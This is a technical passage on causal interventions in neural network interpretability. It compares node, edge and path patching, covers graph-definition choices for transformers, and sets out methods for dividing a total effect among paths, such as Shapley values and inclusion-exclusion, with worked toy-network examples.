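A more direct check is to see which neurons fire, as Grant and colleagues also suggest. Researchers can look for neurons that are active in a mixed-input run but not on a large sample of ordinary prompts. This would catch the neuron that computes x − h. To test whether such detectors work in general, researchers need cases with known answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to construct them by giving a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The model's natural computation stays the same, so researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score a detector on whether it finds them.

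## Node, edge and path interventions compared

A researcher can replace a component's output for every later component that reads it, for one reader only, or along particular routes from the prompt to the output. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, arrange the corresponding interventions in a hierarchy:

- A node intervention gives a variable a value, and everything downstream responds to it.
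- An edge intervention gives a variable a value for the purposes of one outgoing edge. The variable can have a different value on its other edges.
- A path intervention gives the variable at the start of a path a value for the purposes of that path alone.

A node intervention is an edge intervention that sets a variable to the same value on all its outgoing edges, and an edge intervention is a path intervention on paths of length one. Path interventions also require that no chosen path be the beginning of another. If one instruction set A to 1 along A → M and another set A to 0 along A → M → Y, it would be unclear which value of A M should respond to when we compute Y. Path patching always meets this requirement because every path ends at the output.

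The hierarchy also ranks interventions by how much researchers must assume to learn their effects from data. For node interventions, a randomized trial could in principle test the assumptions. Edge interventions require assuming independence across hypothetical worlds, and even that assumption is not enough for path interventions that cannot be written as edge interventions. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, because an experimenter might be able to learn how a gate responds to conflicting inputs. The same is true of a trained network, so interventions there differ in practice in what they can isolate and how much computation they take.

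Interpretability researchers use these names loosely. In *How To Do Patching Fast*, Miller separates node, edge and path patching, and remarks that nobody had explicitly named edge patching before. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "path patching" to mean replacing the activation on a single edge. Wang and colleagues used it for patching a connection between two heads, including every route through the MLPs in between.

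### Why node effects overlap

In the small network from the first section, f0 doubles the input x, f1 squares x + f0, and the output Y is the sum of x, f0 and f1. The clean input is 1, the corrupted input is 0, and the total effect is 12. The table shows how much Y drops when each node or edge is corrupted in an otherwise clean run.

| Intervention | Paths that carry the corrupted input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
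| Node f0 | x → f0 → Y and x → f0 → f1 → Y | 10 |
| Node f1 | x → f1 → Y and x → f0 → f1 → Y | 9 |
| Edge x → f0 | x → f0 → Y and x → f0 → f1 → Y | 10 |
| Edge x → f1 | x → f1 → Y | 5 |
| Edge f0 → f1 | x → f0 → f1 → Y | 8 |
| Edge x → Y | x → Y | 1 |
| Edge f0 → Y | x → f0 → Y | 2 |
| Edge f1 → Y | x → f1 → Y and x → f0 → f1 → Y | 9 |

The losses from noising each node separately add up to 19 points, but noising both together lowers the score by only 11, because the sum includes the 8-point loss for the path through both nodes twice.

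Corrupting the three edges into the output one at a time gives losses of 1, 2 and 9, which add up to exactly 12. Every path ends with one of these edges, so the sum counts each path once. The output is the sum of its inputs, so corrupting one input does not change how much another contributes. Both conditions are necessary. The edges that leave x also split the paths without overlap, but their losses are 10, 5 and 1, which add up to 16, because f1 squares the sum of two inputs.

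This exact division assigns all 9 points that reach the output through f1 to f1, although f1 would contribute only 1 point if it did not receive the clean value of f0. The edges into the output show which component delivers the effect, but not which other components it depends on.

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the distributive law to show how edge interventions can distinguish models that node interventions on the inputs cannot. One model computes x(y + z) and another computes xy + xz. If an experimenter can only set the three inputs and read the result, the two models always give the same answer. For example, both give 14 when x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4. But the second model uses x in two multiplications, so an edge intervention can set x to 0 only in the multiplication by y, which gives 8. The first model has only one edge from x, and setting x to 0 on that edge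 gives 0.

### When one run is enough

Edge patching takes much less compute than general path patching, whose copied graph grows exponentially with the number of layers. A single forward pass can patch any set of edges. Miller's post describes a fast method that stores every component's output on the other prompt. When the forward pass reaches a receiving component, the software adds the difference between the stored and current outputs of each patched source to that component's input. This works because the input is a sum of the sources' outputs, so a change in one output changes the input by the same amount.

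A single run can handle only certain sets of paths. Suppose a researcher runs the clean prompt and overwrites some edges with stored corrupted values. The paths that carry the clean prompt to the output are then all those made entirely of untouched edges, including any she did not intend. If she instead runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites edges with clean values, the same is true of the paths that carry the corrupted prompt.

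A single run that inserts one kind of stored value can realize a set of paths if and only if the clean set or the corrupted set contains every path that can be built from its edges. If the clean set does, we run the clean prompt and insert corrupted values on every edge outside that set. If the corrupted set does, we run the corrupted prompt and insert clean values on every edge outside that set.

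A single path always qualifies, since its edges can be joined in only one way, but the direction of patching may still matter. Miller's post considers a path through head 0.0, an MLP and then head 1.0. Running the corrupted prompt and inserting clean values on every edge outside the path isolates this path. Corrupting the edge from head 0.0 to the MLP in a clean run does not, because the change in the MLP also reaches head 1.1.

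In the small network, every path has an edge that no other path uses, so all 16 sets of paths meet the condition. Failure first becomes possible with three components in series. Add a component f2 that reads x + f0 + f1 and doubles it, and let the output add up x, f0, f1 and f2. Suppose that exactly two paths should carry the clean input:

- X → f0 → f1 → Y
- X → f1 → f2 → Y

Here X is the input. The value of f1 must be (0 + 2)² = 4 along the edge to Y, computed from a clean f0 and a corrupted x, and (1 + 0)² = 1 along the edge to f2, computed from a clean x and a corrupted f0. Then f2 outputs 2, and the network outputs 4 + 2 = 6. We have to evaluate f1 twice because its stored values, 9 from the clean run and 0 from the corrupted run, match neither of these.

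A run that leaves the edges of these two paths clean and corrupts all the others gives f1 a single value of 9, so the output is 9 + 18 = 27 instead of 6. The same edges also form X → f1 → Y and X → f0 → f1 → f2 → Y, so the run measures four paths rather than two. Reversing the roles of the prompts doesn't help, because the corrupted paths together use every edge in the network.

Such failures are uncommon in this network. It has 8 paths and therefore 256 sets of paths, and the condition fails for 32 of these sets, in which f1 must receive two different mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs.

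Miller's post instead states that edge patching works for any hypothesis about the copied graph in which "all instances of a node have the same input". This condition is too strict if read literally. In the small network, corrupting only the path x → f0 → f1 → Y gives the two copies of f0 different inputs, yet patching the edge f0 → f1 is enough. The condition is correct if it applies only to the copies that the run has to compute, not to those whose values the software has stored.

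The post's counterexample follows the pattern of the paths P–V–R and Q–V–S in the second section, with an MLP in place of V. One path runs from head 0.0 through the MLP to head 1.0, and the other runs from head 0.1 through the MLP to head 1.1. The three-component example has the same structure, except that skip connections replace two of the heads.

A run that can insert both clean and corrupted stored values can handle more sets of clean paths. With four components, f0 to f3, suppose the clean paths are X → f1 → Y, X → f0 → f1 → Y and X → f1 → f3 → Y. Then f1 needs three values: a fully clean value for the output, a fully corrupted value for f2, and a mixed value for f3. The set does not meet the condition in either direction, but the software can take the first two values from storage and compute the third. In general, such a run works as long as no component needs more than one mixed value.

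Researchers often test a circuit, the set of components and connections they think produces a behaviour, by keeping the edges outside it at their corrupted values while the edges inside it respond to the clean prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) both describe this test, and the 2024 paper points out that clean information can then flow only through the circuit's edges. The result applies to every path those edges can form. If a researcher draws two separate routes through the same head, the circuit also includes the routes that switch from one to the other at that head, so a good score does not show that the model uses only the two routes she had in mind.

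### How this differs from edge consistency

The single-run condition involves every edge in the graph and determines whether one edge-patched run can compute the effect. It is easy to confuse with edge consistency, which concerns only the edges that leave the treatment and bears on whether population data can identify an effect.

Any edge-consistent set of paths meets the single-run condition. Such a set contains either all or none of the paths that start with a given edge. A path built from edges of the paths in the set must start with the first edge of one of those paths, so it already belongs to the set.

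A set of paths that one run can realize need not be edge consistent. In the small network, the path x → f0 → f1 → Y is not edge consistent by itself, because the edge x → f0 also begins the path x → f0 → Y. This makes f0 a recanting witness, but patching the edge f0 → f1 still isolates the path in one run. One run can realize all 16 sets of paths in the small network, but only 8 of them are edge consistent. With three components, there are 256 sets, of which one run can realize 224 and 16 are edge consistent.

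The two fields also mean slightly different things by an intervention on an edge. In statistics, it assigns the edge a fixed value, the same for everyone. Patching f0 → f1 across a dataset instead inserts whatever f0 computed from each pair's corrupted prompt. The equivalent in a population is a path-specific effect that starts at the treatment, with f0 as its recanting witness. The problem with f0 is therefore consistent with *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), which states that the effect of a statistical edge intervention is always identifiable in a graph without hidden variables, provided the disturbances are independent.

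### The residual stream and attention inputs

Which edges a network has depends on how it is drawn as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists how the graph is defined among the choices that affect which circuit a search finds, and *MechRL* (2026) calls the level of detail a modelling choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes two equivalent ways to draw a transformer. One follows the residual stream from layer to layer, and the other has a direct edge from every component to each later component that reads its output.

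In the first drawing of the small network, x and f0 both feed a node s for the residual stream, which feeds f1 and the output. Corrupting the edge f0 → s gives a loss of 10, the same as noising f0, because the change reaches both f1 and the output. The second drawing has separate edges from f0 to f1 and from f0 to the output, and corrupting them separately gives losses of 8 and 2, respectively.

The two drawings have the same four paths from input to output, and any set of paths has the same effect in both. They differ in which sets a single edge-patched run can realize. If only x → f0 → Y and x → f1 → Y carry the clean input, the output should be 3, with 2 from f0 and 1 from f1. One run gives this result in the drawing with direct edges. In the drawing with a stream node, both paths pass through s and their edges also form the other two paths, so a run that keeps those edges clean gives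 the full clean output of 12. A single run can realize any of the 16 sets with direct edges, but only 14 of them with a stream node.

Researchers also have to decide whether an attention head has one input or separate inputs for its query, key and value. *MechRL* describes its nodes as heads and MLP layers and gives GPT-2 small roughly 32,000 edges. Counting one edge for each earlier component that an input reads gives 11,611 edges with one input per head and 32,491 with three. The published figure therefore appears to count queries, keys and values separately.

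Treating a head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges makes it possible to tell whether an earlier component changes where the head attends or what it copies. But the effects of patching the three edges separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together. For example, an attention score is a product of a query and a key. If both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting either or both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the separate losses add up to 2 while the joint loss is 1.

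### Edges at each token position

Each component runs at every token position, so two components can have many connections between them. Most automated methods treat these connections as one edge, which a circuit must include at every position or not at all. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) instead give each component a separate node at each position.

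The graph can also include edges between positions, since attention heads move information from one token to another. Suppose a head at position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3. It combines its own query with three keys and three values. A researcher can patch the value it receives from position 1, while the same head at other positions still receives the original value. The attention weight on position 1 stays the same and is applied to the patched value. Patching a key or the query changes the attention weights but not the values.

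The position-aware graph for GPT-2 small has an average of 593,474 edges on one version of the indirect object task, about 18 times as many as the position-agnostic graph. The graph for the larger Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million edges on the same task. A circuit's size is therefore meaningful only relative to how the graph is defined. A circuit with 1,000 edges would contain 8.6% of GPT-2 small's edges with one input per head, 3.1% with separate queries, keys and values, and 0.2% with separate positions. Miller's post compares two software libraries by the proportion of edges they include, because the libraries count edges differently.

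Haklay and colleagues identify two ways that ignoring position can distort a ranking of edges. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores cancel and the edge looks unimportant. An edge with a large score at one position can also rank below an edge with moderate scores at many positions.

To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using a gradient-based estimate of each edge's effect. They compared a ranking that let scores from different positions cancel with one that did not. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%. The results were similar when they compared adding up an edge's absolute scores with taking its largest score. The top 1% differed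 by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control.

Despite these differences, the position-agnostic ranking is sometimes right. Summing an edge's signed scores across positions estimates the effect of patching it at all positions at once, and opposing contributions do cancel under that intervention. But the sum is a poor guide to which individual connections the model uses.

Haklay and colleagues found that on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of position-agnostic circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Faithfulness here means how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Part of the saving may come from the counting method, since a position-agnostic circuit has to include an edge at every position even if only one matters. The comparison is still informative because those extra edges also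 let clean information through.

Separate positions are harder to use when prompts differ in length. A person's name or an event may be one token in one prompt and several in another, so position 5 does not always have the same role. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides the prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject or the pronoun, and they treat each span as one position. An edge between two spans stands for all the edges between tokens in those spans, and its score is the sum of their scores.

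The choice of spans affects how faithful the circuits are. For the greater-than task, a language model given only the prompts put all four digits of the start year in one span. When it was also given information about which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. The coarser schema gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes.

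Some prompts cannot easily share a schema. The indirect object task includes sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and others that begin "When John and Mary". Both can end with John giving something to Mary, so the first name is the recipient in one version and the giver in the other. Haklay and colleagues analyse the two versions separately. A common schema would have to put both names in one span, which would mix signals that must stay separate for the circuit to work.

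### Normalization and MLPs

Layer normalization raises a similar question, because its scale depends on everything in the residual stream. A simplified version divides the stream by its length. If one component contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so a component that reads the stream receives (0.6, 0.8).

Now suppose the second component's corrupted output is zero. If we recompute the scale, the reader receives (1, 0), so the first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1 although we didn't change the component that wrote it. If we freeze the scale at its clean value, the reader receives (0.6, 0). A reader that uses only the first coordinate would show an effect when we recompute the scale but not when we freeze it.

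Recomputing the normalization scale and freezing it both measure well-defined paths. If we draw the scale as a separate node, each component affects the later component that reads its output by two routes, directly and through the scale. Recomputing the scale includes both routes, while freezing it includes only the direct one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat normalization as part of the attention head that follows it, so a patched connection to a head includes the effect on its scale.

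Whether we recompute or freeze the normalization scale also affects whether the total effect divides exactly among the edges into the output. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream again before computing the logits. If we recompute this final scale for each edge, the losses generally do not add up to the total effect. Freezing it at its clean value makes them add up exactly, but to an effect that excludes the change in scale.

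The original transformer and BERT normalize the residual stream itself after each addition, so they would also require a different implementation. In the comments on his post, Miller says that the fast method does not work with this design, though he knows of no model that uses it. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that each component reads, so a component's output stays in the stream unchanged.

MLPs can be nodes, as in Haklay and colleagues' graph, or parts of edges, as in Wang and colleagues' procedure. In the small network, treating f1 as part of the edge raised the effect of f0 on the output from 2 to 10.

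Absorbing f1 into the edges also means that the edge effects no longer add up to the total effect. The output now has only two inputs, x and f0, and equals their sum plus the square of their sum. Corrupting its edge from x lowers the output by 6 and corrupting its edge from f0 lowers it by 10, for a total of 16 instead of 12. The fast implementation fails for the same reason. Once an MLP lies inside an edge, the change in the reader's input no longer equals the change in the source's output.

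### Which rewrites preserve the effect

Drawing a computational graph in finer detail can replace one path with several. If we assign all the new paths the same prompt as the old path, every original component receives the same inputs and computes the same values, so the path-specific effect stays the same. If we select only some of the new paths, we measure an effect that the coarser graph could not express.

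| Rewrite | What it does to a path | New comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the stream nodes with direct edges | Leaves it as one path | None, though one run can realize more sets |
| Divide an attention layer into heads | Gives each head its own path | Between heads |
| Separate the query, key and value | Makes three paths at each head | Between a head's inputs |
| Separate the token positions | Gives each sequence of positions its own path | Between positions |
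| Draw an MLP inside an edge as a node | Separates routes through and around the MLP | Between direct and MLP-mediated effects |
| Draw the normalization scale as a node | Separates direct routes from those through the scale | Between a component's content and its effect on scale |

Merging nodes is safe only if the paths being combined are either all selected or all left out. For example, a researcher who selects only the paths through one head cannot merge that head with the rest of its layer. She also cannot merge the positions in a span if some of the selected paths go through only one of its tokens.

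Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also divide an activation into its average over the dataset and its deviation from that average, in addition to the projection and remainder described earlier. The average is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the test measures only the effect of the deviation.

Both divisions preserve the activation's effect when its parts change together. Changing the parts separately can have large effects even when changing the whole activation has none, as with the component in the copied-graph section that always outputs 1. A finer graph is therefore useful only if the model's later layers treat the parts differently.

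## Mediator order and the division of the total effect

Once researchers have chosen a graph, they often want to know what share of the total effect each path carries. Patching the paths one at a time doesn't answer this, because the separate effects may not add up to the total. In the small network from the first section, the total effect is 12. Corrupting each of the four paths separately in a clean run gives losses that add up to 16, while giving each path the clean input separately in a corrupted run gives gains that add up to 8. Several methods divide the total effect exactly, and they differ in how they treat the interaction between paths.

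### How many definitions a path's effect has

A path is "on" if it carries the clean prompt and "off" if it carries the corrupted one. A path's effect is the change in output when we switch it on and leave the other paths as they are. Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, counts the possible definitions of this effect for K mediators in causal order. A path can visit or skip each mediator, so there are 2^K paths. When we switch one path on, each of the other 2^K − 1 can be on or off, so the effect of that path has 2^(2^K − 1) possible definitions.

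| Mediators | Paths | Definitions of each path's effect | Exact divisions among single paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 2 × 10^13 |

The last column follows from a result in Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. With one mediator, the direct and indirect effects have two definitions each, and only two of the four possible sums equal the total effect. If we treat f0 as the only mediator in the small network, every path that avoids it counts as direct. Switching on the direct paths raises the output by 2 if f0 is corrupted and by 6 if it is clean. Switching on the paths through f0 raises the output by 6 if the direct paths are off and by 10 if they are on. The sums 2 + 10 and 6 + 6 equal the total effect of 12, while 2 + 6 and 6 + 10 do not.

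If we switch the paths on one at a time and define each path's effect as the change in output at its step, the effects add up to the total effect, because the last step ends at the clean output. With two mediators, there are four paths and eight ways to define each path's effect, which gives 4,096 possible sums. Daniel and colleagues prove that exactly 24 of these equal the total effect in general, one for each order in which we can switch on the four paths. With n mediators, there are 2^n paths and therefore (2^n)! orders.

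Only the 24 sums that follow an order equal the total effect in every network. Other sums can equal it by coincidence. In the small network, 2,048 of the 4,096 sums equal the total of 12 because two of its paths don't interact with anything.

Albert and Nelson reported each path's effect, measured with all other paths off, as a proportion of the sum of these effects. Daniel and colleagues point out that this is not a proportion of the total effect. In the small network, the path through f0 and then f1 gains 4 points when it alone is on, which is half of the sum of 8 but a third of the total effect.

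### Where the interaction goes

In the copied graph of the small network, the output is (2·x3 + x2)² + 2·x1 + x0. The direct path, x0, always contributes 1, and the path through f0 only, x1, always contributes 2. The other two paths meet at f1, which squares their sum, so their effects depend on which one we switch on first:

- If we start with the path through f1 only, it contributes 1, and the path through f0 and then f1 contributes 8.
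- If we start with the path through f0 and then f1, it contributes 4, and the path through f1 only contributes 5.

Both pairs of contributions add up to 9. Each path contributes 4 more points when it is turned on second, because the interaction appears only when both paths are on. Half of the 24 orders give the first pair and half give the second. The path that passes only through f1 therefore accounts for either 8% or 42% of the total effect, depending on the order.

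Published decompositions use both orders. In their main example, Daniel and colleagues switch on the direct path first, then the paths through the first mediator only, the second only, and both. In the small network, this gives effects of 1, 2, 1 and 8. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) starts with all paths on and switches them off in the same order, which is equivalent to switching them on in reverse. The four effects are then 1, 2, 5 and 4.

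### One term for each mediator

Listing every path becomes impractical with more than two or three mediators. For K mediators, Zhou instead divides the total effect into K + 1 terms. One is the direct effect, and each of the others covers all paths that reach a given mediator first. The term for M_k includes 2^(K − k) paths, because a path can then visit or skip each of the K − k later mediators. With three mediators, the terms for M1, M2 and M3 cover four, two and one paths respectively, for a total of eight with the direct path.

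These bundles follow from the recanting witness theorem. All the paths in a bundle share their first edge, so each bundle is edge consistent and its effect is identifiable from population data. The bundles still have to be switched on in some order, and there are (K + 1)! possible orders.

For two mediators, the first bundle contains the paths treatment → M1 → Y and treatment → M1 → M2 → Y. Zhou and Wodtke (2025) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that if the mediators did not affect each other, the second path would not exist and each of the three terms would be a single path.

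Three sources use the same bundles but different orders. The table shows each order applied to the small network, with f0 as the first mediator and f1 as the second.

| Source | Order of switching on | Direct | First mediator | Second mediator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Direct, second, first | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Kundu and colleagues | Second, first, direct | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* | Direct, first, second | 1 | 6 | 5 |

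The first two rows match only because the direct path does not interact with the others. If it did, moving it from first to last would change its share of the total effect.

Daniel and colleagues also describe the opposite bundling, in which a path belongs to the last mediator it visits. In the small network, this puts both paths through f1 in the same bundle, and the terms are 1, 2 and 9 in every order. The interaction now lies within one bundle, so it doesn't have to be divided between bundles. The drawback is that this bundling attributes to f1 a signal that came mostly from f0. Patching can compute these terms, but they generally can't be identified from population data because paths in different bundles share the first edge, A → M1.

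### What the 2026 work adds

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their division is "fundamentally order-dependent" and present it as one valid choice among several. They mainly add methods for estimating the K + 1 terms with continuous, binary and count outcomes, and a test for whether a term is zero.

In their linear model, let α_k be the direct effect of the treatment on M_k, β_k the direct effect of M_k on the outcome, and ξ_{j|k} the direct effect of M_k on a later mediator M_j. The effect of M_k on the outcome along all routes is

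η_k = β_k + Σ over j > k of ξ_{j|k} · η_j,

starting from η_K = β_K for the last mediator. The term for M_k is then α_k·η_k for each unit of change in the treatment. With two mediators, this gives α1·(β1 + ξ·β2) for the first and α2·β2 for the second. Each product of coefficients is the effect of one path, and no product depends on whether the other paths are on, so the order makes no difference.

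Testing such a term is difficult because a product is zero if either factor is zero, and the usual test statistics behave differently in the two cases. Standard tests therefore tend to be too conservative and miss real effects. Kundu and colleagues combine a standardized statistic with data splitting and show that the resulting test controls the false positive rate even when it is unknown which factor is zero. They use it to study risk factors for diabetes and prenatal influences on obesity in adolescents.

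The result can be zero even when paths in the bundle are active. If β1 = 1, ξ = 1 and β2 = −1, the two routes from M1 to the outcome cancel and η1 is zero. The test also doesn't solve the problem of order, because it depends on how each term is already defined. It is less useful for patching, where researchers can compute the effect for each prompt pair and test the average without estimating a product.

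In their introductory case with two mediators, Kundu and colleagues define the term for M1 as the sum of its two single-path effects, which is 2 + 4 = 6 in the small network. Their general formula for K mediators switches the two paths together and gives 10. The difference is again the interaction of 4, which is easy to overlook in the first definition. The two definitions agree in the linear models they go on to estimate, but when there are interactions, only the general formula gives a quantity that is identifiable from population data.

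### Causal order and switching order

Causal order describes which mediators can affect which others. When we divide up the total effect, we also choose a switching order, which is the order in which we change the paths' inputs from corrupted to clean. The causal order does not determine the switching order, since the table above shows three switching orders for the same causal order. At every step, the network computes f0 before f1, and only the inputs to the paths change.

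If the earlier mediator, f0, is switched on first, its share is 6. This is its denoising effect, because everything that bypasses f0 is still off. If f0 is switched on last, its share is 10, which is its noising effect. Choosing an order is therefore the same kind of choice as choosing between noising and denoising, but with more options.

In medicine, the causal order of the mediators can be uncertain. Daniel and colleagues study whether heavy drinking raises blood pressure through body mass index or through a liver enzyme, and they caution that not knowing which mediator affects the other would create further problems that they don't address. In a transformer, the architecture determines the causal order between layers.

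Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no causal order and no path visits two of them. A layer of 12 heads therefore has 13 routes, one through each head and one that bypasses them all, while 12 mediators in series would have 4,096. Even with fewer paths, a head's contribution can depend on the order in which we switch the heads from corrupted to clean. Suppose two parallel heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later MLP squares their sum. The first head we switch adds 1 to the MLP's output and the second adds 3, and the architecture does not determine which should come first.

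One solution is to treat each whole layer as a single mediator. Zhou's definitions allow this because a mediator can consist of several variables with unspecified relations between them. GPT-2 small then has 24 mediators, one for each attention layer and each MLP layer. There are about 16.8 million paths between layers, but Zhou's division has only 25 terms. To compute the division for one order, a researcher needs the clean run, the corrupted run and 24 intermediate runs, each of which takes a single edge-patched pass.

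The terms cover very unequal numbers of paths. Half of all the paths pass through the first attention layer, so its term covers about 8.4 million of them, while the term for the last MLP covers one. A large first term may only mean that most of the computation starts in that layer. To learn which heads or later layers matter, the researcher has to divide the paths in that term further, which again requires choosing an order for paths that interact.

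### Averaging over orders

If we have no reason to prefer one order, we can average over all of them. In the small network, the path through f1 alone gets (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and the path through f0 and then f1 gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6. The direct path gets 1 and the path through f0 alone gets 2, so the shares add up to 12.

Daniel and colleagues propose this average for two mediators and call the results summary effects. Each summary effect is a weighted average of a path's eight definitions. The definition with all other paths off and the one with all other paths on each get a weight of 1/4, because each occurs in 6 of the 24 orders. The other six definitions each occur in 2 orders and get a weight of 1/12.

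These weights are those of the Shapley value for four players. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. He proved that it is the only rule that always meets four conditions, which for paths amount to the following:

- The shares add up to the total effect.
- A path that never changes the output gets zero.
- Two paths that have the same effect against every background get the same share.
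- If the outcome is the sum of two measures, each path's share is the sum of its shares for the two measures.

The third condition is the hardest to justify for a network, because it treats paths as interchangeable, and the number of paths depends on how we draw the graph. Suppose the output is 1 if two paths are both on and 0 otherwise. Each path gets 1/2. Now redraw the second path as two, one through a head's query and one through its value, and suppose the output is 1 only if all three paths are on. Each then gets 1/3, so the share of what used to be the second path rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the network hasn't changed.

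The average can also hide large differences. In the second coin model from the section on recanting witnesses, the treatment reaches Y along two paths, and Y is 1 only if exactly one of them is on. Whichever path we switch on first raises Y by 1, and the other lowers it by 1. Both Shapley values are zero, although each path changes Y every time we switch it. For this reason, Daniel and colleagues recommend also reporting the variance of a path's effect across definitions, with the same weights. The variance is 1 for both paths in the coin model. In the small network, it is 4 for the two paths through f1 and 0 for the other two.

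Daniel and colleagues know of no experiment that would yield a summary effect for two or more mediators, although there is one for a single mediator. The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation for the 25 bundles in GPT-2 small would require a run for every combination of bundles switched on and off, or about 33.6 million runs for each prompt pair. Researchers can instead estimate the shares by averaging over a random sample of orders.

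Daniel and colleagues also offer an alternative for cases with a natural reference state. If a new treatment is to replace a standard one, a path's effect is easiest to interpret when all the other paths are held at the standard treatment. With two mediators, 6 of the 24 divisions include that effect for a given path. However, choosing it for one path constrains the choices for the others. If the path through f1 alone is assigned 1, its effect with all other paths off, then the path through f0 and then f1 must be assigned 8.

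### Reporting the interaction separately

Another option is to leave the interaction unassigned. Inclusion–exclusion starts with the effect of each path when it alone is on, then adds a correction for each pair, each group of three and so on. For two paths, p and q, the correction is

Y(both on) − Y(only p on) − Y(only q on) + Y(both off).

For the two paths through f1, the correction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The corrections for all other pairs and larger groups are zero, so the total effect is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 12. If we start from the clean run instead, we add the separate losses and subtract the overlap, which gives 1 + 2 + 5 + 8 − 4 = 12.

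| Rule | Direct | f0 only | f1 only | f0, then f1 | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each path on alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 8 |
| Each path off alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | – | 16 |
| In sequence, f1 only before f0, then f1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | – | 12 |
| In sequence, f0, then f1 before f1 only | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | – | 12 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Inclusion–exclusion from the corrupted run | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
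| Inclusion–exclusion from the clean run | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | −4 | 12 |

The other rules differ in how they assign the corrections. A sequential division gives each correction to whichever of its paths comes last in the order, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. Inclusion–exclusion needs neither an order nor an equal split, but it requires a reference state and assigns only part of the total effect to single paths. It also produces up to 15 terms for four paths and 255 for eight.

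*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* takes a related approach to population data, but its interactions are between variables rather than paths. It has separate terms for effects due to mediation, to the interaction between the treatment and a mediator, and to both at once. Some of these terms depend on a reference level for each mediator, which the researcher still has to choose.

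### When all the rules agree

The rules give the same answer if the output is additive in the path inputs, which means that it is a constant plus a separate function of each input:

Y = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn).

Switching on path i then changes the output by gi(clean) − gi(corrupted), regardless of what the other paths carry. All definitions of the path's effect therefore give the same value, every correction is zero, and neither the order nor the reference state matters.

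The converse is also true for a given prompt pair. Suppose each path has the same effect whichever other paths are on. We can reach any combination of paths by starting from the corrupted run and switching them on one at a time, and each path changes the output by its own fixed effect. The output is therefore the corrupted output plus the effects of the paths that are on. This condition has to hold for each prompt pair, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in an average over pairs.

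A network with only linear components meets the condition, but a nonlinear component does not always violate it. If f1 in the small network read only f0, a single path would pass through it and the output would be additive, even though f1 squares its input. Interactions arise when paths with different inputs meet before a nonlinear step. In a transformer, such paths meet in the residual stream before every MLP, normalization and attention pattern. The size of these interactions in real models has to be measured.

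Additivity also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose an expected count is 1 with both paths off, 2 with either one on and 4 with both on. The first path we switch on adds 1 and the second adds 2, so a path's effect depends on the order if we measure it as a difference. It doesn't if we measure it as a ratio, because each path doubles the count in either order. Kundu and colleagues define effects on count outcomes as ratios, which multiply to the total effect, and the order makes no difference in their log-linear model. They use odds ratios for binary outcomes, and these do depend on the order in their probit model. That model passes a weighted sum through the normal distribution function, so the log odds are not linear in the sum.

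### Path expansion with fixed attention

A transformer without MLPs is nearly additive if we also fix where its heads attend. Elhage and colleagues use this property in what they call path expansion. Let A be a head's attention pattern, a matrix of weights between positions, and let W_OV be the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head copies. For a fixed A, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

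Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the one that turns the final vector into logits. The symbol ⊗ combines a matrix that acts across positions with one that acts on the vector at each position, and Id leaves positions unchanged. A model with one attention layer is a product of three steps: embed, add the heads' outputs to the stream, and compute the logits. Multiplying out the product gives a sum with one term for each path:

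Id ⊗ W_U·W_E + Σ over heads h of A^h ⊗ (W_U·W_OV^h·W_E).

The first term is the direct path. It moves no information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is a path through one head, through which earlier tokens can raise or lower the logits of possible next tokens. A^h determines the weight on each earlier token.

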